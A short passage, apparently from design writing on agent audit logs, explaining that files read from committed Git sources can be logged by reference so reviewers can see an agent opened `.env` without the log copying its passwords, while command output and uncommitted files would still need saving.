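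Much of the text an agent reads also exists elsewhere. If the agent reads a source file that hasn't changed since the last commit, the log needs only the file name, line range and commit identifier, and a reviewer can retrieve the exact text from Git. The log could then show that the agent had opened `.env` without copying the passwords. A reference like this wouldn't work for command output or for a file with uncommitted changes. A harness would have to save those when the agent reads them, and they are just as likely to contain a secret.
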